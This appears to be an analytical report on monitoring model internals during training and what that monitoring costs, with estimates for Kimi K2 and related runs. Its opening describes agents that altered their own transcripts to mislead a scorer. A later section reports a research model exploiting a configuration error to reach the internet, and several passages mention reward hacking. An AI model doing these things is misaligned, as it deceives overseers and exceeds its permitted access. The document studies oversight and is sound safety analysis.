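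The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how little internal evidence investigators can have, even after a serious incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

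Activations would have been a useful second source of evidence here, because editing a transcript does not change the computation that produced it. But METR could not query the main model involved, which was a research model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. This shows only that neither report relies on internal evidence, since OpenAI may have taken readings that it did not publish.

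Monitoring text still has a role in both reports. OpenAI states that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. In this incident, turning on that existing tool would have helped more than developing a new one.

### Google, Meta and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind has changed direction in a similar way to Anthropic. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its interpretability team describes moving from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical safety problems and measuring the results. As Henry notes, the team also concedes that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. Current reinforcement learning runs involve all of these, so a developer can't assume that a probe tested on short prompts will work there.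 Google's account of the accident during Gemini 4 Argon's development describes what the model wrote and how it solved tasks, not its activations.

Meta's best-known disclosure is older and concerns numerical stability. While training OPT-175B, its largest OPT model, the team noticed that the size of the final layer's activations spiked when the loss diverged. The team reported in its 2022 paper on the model that it chose restart points after which this size trended downward. Internal inspection therefore helped it decide how far back to restart training. Meta does not appear to have published a similar account of monitoring for reward hacking or changes of character.

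The same holds for Chinese developers. Moonshot also recorded attention logits in Kimi K2 to monitor stability, but this led to an automatic response at every step, which Anthropic does not report for its features. The published readings of reward hacking in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max come from Goodfire, an outside group that examined the released models.

### No detection rates or lead times

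Anthropic presents the Mythos Preview episodes as case studies and as evidence that internal inspection can be useful for monitoring training. Its account of the pipeline doesn't include a detection rate, lead time or number of missed cases. It also doesn't state how many transcripts the researchers sampled, how many they flagged or how many flags turned out to be real problems, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the flags were correct.

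For each confirmed problem, Anthropic could easily publish the training step at which internal inspection first flagged it and the step at which text monitoring or behavioural tests found it, including cases where the internal flag came later. No other developer appears to have published a lead time from a production run either.

Measuring a detection rate takes more work, because someone has to plant known cases. If a team hid 50 bad transcripts in the sample and the pipeline found 40, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Some of the planted transcripts should contain text that looks innocent. Otherwise the test would mainly measure how well the pipeline finds problems that a text monitor could also find.

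Anthropic tests parts of its monitoring. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on red-teaming the company's reinforcement learning monitoring, which means deliberately trying to defeat it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers evaluations of its automated offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact. Results for a monitor that reads text would not carry over to one that reads features, so each needs its own test. Anthropic has also disclosed, in general terms, that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, though it does not believe they pose a significant safety risk.

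## What the monitoring costs

Developers appear to have published nothing about what they spend on internal monitoring. A model's published dimensions are enough to estimate the computing and storage required, and both are small for most instruments. Staff time costs more, and so does an idle cluster if an alarm stops the run.

### Probes on a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2 is a good worked example because its dimensions are public. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct*, a reference page for the model, lists 61 layers, activations with 7,168 entries and 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. As a common rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

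| Work on one token | Operations | Compared with a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 14,336 | 0.00002% |
| 1,000 probes at each of the 61 layers | 0.9 billion | 1.4% |
| Encoding with a dictionary of 512,000 features | 7.3 billion | 11% |
| Encoding with a dictionary of 2.1 million features | 30 billion | 47% |
| Forward pass | 64 billion | 100% |
| Forward and backward pass | 192 billion | 300% |

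These are estimates. The rule ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so a real forward pass takes somewhat more compute.

A probe needs so little arithmetic that reading the activation from memory takes longer than the calculation. Running one probe on every token of K2's pretraining would require reading 2.2 × 10¹⁷ bytes. A GPU that reads 3 trillion bytes a second could read that much in about 20 hours, while the training took millions of GPU-hours.

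Probes also take a smaller share of the compute as models grow. The newer Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists its activation width as 7,168, the same as K2's. A probe on K3 therefore takes as many operations as one on K2, although the forward pass takes more than three times as many.

Running fixed texts through saved checkpoints takes few extra forward passes. K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Putting a million tokens through each of 1,000 checkpoints would add 6.4 × 10¹⁹, or 0.002%. Counting dead neurons on 20 million tokens per checkpoint would add 0.04%. Refitting a probe needs another pass over its reference set, which takes about the same compute per token.

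### Dictionaries

Of the monitoring instruments, only a large dictionary could noticeably slow a run. Encoding every training token with 2.1 million features would add about 16% to K2's training compute, and the encoder would take up 30 gigabytes of GPU memory at 16 bits per weight. Encoding only one token in a thousand would reduce the extra compute to about 0.016%.

The monitoring program can also compute only the features being monitored. Top-k autoencoders make this difficult because the program has to calculate every feature to find the k largest. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) took an autoencoder that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4o and replaced its top-k rule with a fixed threshold, chosen to keep an average of 64 features active per token. Each feature's value then depends only on its own weights.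 On K2, reading 50 features this way would take as much compute as 50 probes, about 0.001% of a forward pass.

Training the dictionary takes more compute. Tillman and Mossing list 136 billion pretraining tokens, 7.7 billion tokens of conversations and eight training epochs for a dictionary of 512,000 features. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in a dictionary about four times as large.

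Training a dictionary of the smaller size on K2 would take at most about 0.5% of K2's training compute if the 136 billion tokens include all eight epochs. If each epoch covered 136 billion tokens, it would take about 2%, and the team would have to store nearly 2 petabytes of activations to avoid rerunning the model for every epoch.

### Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives measured figures for a model of this size. The company collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, for 3 billion tokens, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. At 16 bits per number, the activations should fill

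3 billion × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 43 terabytes

and Goodfire reports about 33 terabytes after compression.

A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes finished in six hours, which is about 480 GPU-hours, or $960 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken the same hardware close to a week.

Goodfire's commercial interest matters here too. Anthropic has invested in it, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. But the speed is plausible, and if anything it shows that estimates of GPU time based on arithmetic are too low. If each GPU performed 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for training on Nvidia's H100, the forward passes would have taken 133 GPU-hours, but the job took 3.6 times as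 long. At Goodfire's speed, running a million test tokens through each of 1,000 checkpoints would take about 160 GPU-hours, or $320, plus the time to load the checkpoints.

Storage would become a problem if a team tried to keep every activation. Activations from a single layer for all of K2's pretraining would fill about 220 petabytes. One 16-bit probe score per token would fill 31 terabytes, slightly less than Goodfire's sample, so it makes sense to save the scores and discard most of the activations.

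The checkpoints are larger than many of the measurements. K2's weights take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits, so 1,000 copies would need about 2.1 petabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $42,000 a month. A team could run its test texts on each checkpoint right after saving it and then keep only one checkpoint in ten, but this would make it harder to go back and date a change precisely.

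### Building monitors into a distributed system

The calculations assume that the activation is in one place and ready to read. But large models run on many processors, and the software that makes them fast also makes their activations hard to collect.

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models efficiently. SGLang joins unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so Goodfire had to label every activation with its source text and position. K2 was also split across eight GPUs, each of which computed part of the result. Goodfire read the activations after the MLP's output joined the residual stream, when the GPUs had already combined their parts, so it didn't have to assemble the activations itself.

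Copying activations to disk could have slowed the model badly, so Goodfire first copied each one to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast. A separate process then moved it to ordinary memory and then to disk while the model kept running. Goodfire also ran the model on finished texts instead of having it generate new ones, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but generates new tokens one at a time.

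A delay matters more in a training run, because all the processors normally have to finish a step before any can start the next. Olmo 3 32B took about 5.4 seconds per step in pretraining. If a monitor delayed each step by a tenth of a second, the run would take about 19 hours longer, and the extra time on its 1,024 GPUs would cost $40,000. Measuring only every tenth step would cut that to $4,000.

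*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model trained with Muon, describes finding the largest attention logits across all processors and applying QK-Clip every 10 steps, whereas Moonshot did so at every step. The amount of data is tiny. Moonshot's K2 has 64 attention heads in each of 61 layers, so one value per head comes to 3,904 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes.

The main work is making the automatic response safe, because it can cause faults of its own. In preliminary experiments for Motif 3, a clipping rule shrank a shared set of key weights faster than training could restore them, and the weights eventually fell towards zero. Estimates based on operations per token don't include the time needed to test for such faults.

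In reinforcement learning, the team also has to decide which program should run the probe. One program generates the transcripts and another usually updates the weights. The second has to process the transcripts anyway, so a probe there adds almost no compute. But by then the model has finished its attempt, so the probe can't stop a dangerous action. To do that, the team would have to build the probe into the program that generates the transcripts, where extra time spent on each token slows the run.

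Specialist help from Goodfire can cost up to seven figures for a staffed research project, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with the company's chief technology officer. Goodfire's self-service research tool costs $1,000 per user per month, excluding computing. Assigning two of its own engineers for three months instead would cost a developer $200,000, assuming $400,000 per person per year.

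### Labels and readers

A probe is cheap to run partly because someone has already labelled its examples. In one test, Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. If an expert needed 15 minutes to label a long coding transcript, labelling 2,610 of them would take about 650 hours and cost about $65,000 at $100 an hour.

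Labels take much less work to produce where a program can check the answer. In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each factual question five times and had a language model mark the replies against an answer key. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time, and drew 10,000 examples from these. Automatic checking works for mistakes and known reward hacks, but not for a trait such as concealment, which has no answer key.

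A team can also use more compute to reduce the number of labels it needs. Tillman and Mossing's "prompted probing" gives the model the text along with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and then applies a probe to the activations. It needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe, but the model has to process the text again.

Putting each question after the text reduces computation, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result for every question. For a transcript of 5,000 tokens and ten questions of 40 tokens each, the model processes 5,400 tokens this way, compared with more than 50,000 if each question comes before the text.

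Asking the model for its verdict was reasonable when few labels were available, though probes did substantially better with enough labels. The cost of asking depends heavily on which model reads the transcripts. A second copy of K2 reading a million transcripts of 5,000 tokens at Goodfire's speed would need about 800 GPU-hours, or $1,600, before writing any verdicts. A probe could score the same transcripts in under a minute of GPU time if the activations were already in memory.

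Careful investigation with a commercial model is expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on API credits investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, or around $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. That figure overstates the cost of routine monitoring, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens and METR also had to analyse a large message board. It still suggests that a team can afford this kind of scrutiny for only a small number of flags.

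Having people read flagged transcripts can cost more than all the computing if the threshold for flagging is too loose. At one minute per transcript and $100 an hour, reading the false alarms from 100 million attempts would cost $1.7 million at a false alarm rate of 1%, and $17,000 at 0.01%.

### When a run stops

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it halted some training after an autonomous cyberattack, according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the September pause lasted 11 days.

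Although both pauses followed security incidents rather than readings from inside a model, they show how long a developer may need to understand and fix a serious problem. If a run like K2's used 2,048 GPUs, leaving them all idle would cost about $98,000 a day, or nearly $1.1 million over 11 days. The loss could be much smaller, because a developer can often give idle GPUs other work, or larger, if the delay postponed a profitable release.

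### The price of a lost or repeated run

No developer appears to have published what a failed run of a leading model cost, so this figure has to be estimated too. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, K2's pretraining would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours. The same calculation gives 730,000 GPU-hours for Olmo 3 32B, but its pretraining was reported to take 44 days on 1,024 GPUs, or nearly 1.1 million GPU-hours. If K2's pretraining exceeded the calculated time by the same proportion, repeating it would take about 3 million GPU-hours, or $6 million. This excludes salaries, trial runs and post-training.

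The table adds up a fairly generous monitoring programme for such a run.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One probe on all pretraining tokens | under $100 | calculated |
| A million test tokens at 1,000 checkpoints | $320 | Goodfire's measured speed |
| Storing 1,000 checkpoints for two months | $83,000 | calculated size, assumed price |
| Training a dictionary of 512,000 features | $30,000 to $115,000 | OpenAI's reported token counts, calculated compute |
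| Two engineers for three months | $200,000 | assumed |
| Labelling 2,610 transcripts | $65,000 | OpenAI's reported number of passages, assumed time |
| Reading 10,000 flagged transcripts | $17,000 | assumed |

Monitoring costs between $400,000 and $480,000 in total, or about 7% to 8% of the cost of repeating the run. Well over half of the total is labour. A team that already has the software and the labelled examples could monitor its next run for far less.

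Preventing a failure rarely saves the price of the whole run, however. Without the internal alarm, the team would usually have found the problem later by other means, so the monitor saves only the training in between:

expected saving = chance of a useful warning × share of the run saved × cost of the run

SmolLM3's faulty starting weights went unnoticed for about 9% of the planned tokens. A warning that saved 9% of K2's pretraining would be worth about $550,000. If one run in ten had such a fault and the monitor always caught it, the expected saving would be $55,000 per run. That would easily cover a few probes and a check of the starting weights, but not the whole programme in the table.

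The case for internal inspection is stronger if the problem would otherwise persist until release. If a model hides its reward hacking, the developer might have to repeat weeks of post-training or deal with an attack on another company. Nobody has a good estimate of how often internal inspection would prevent these outcomes, and the developer's training budget would not include the harm to outsiders.

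Larger runs also raise both the value of a correct warning and the cost of a false alarm. For a run that cost $600 million, the labour in the table would be only about 0.05% of the total, and a warning that saved 1% of the training would be worth $6 million. If the run lasted two months, one false alarm that left the cluster idle for a day would waste nearly $10 million.
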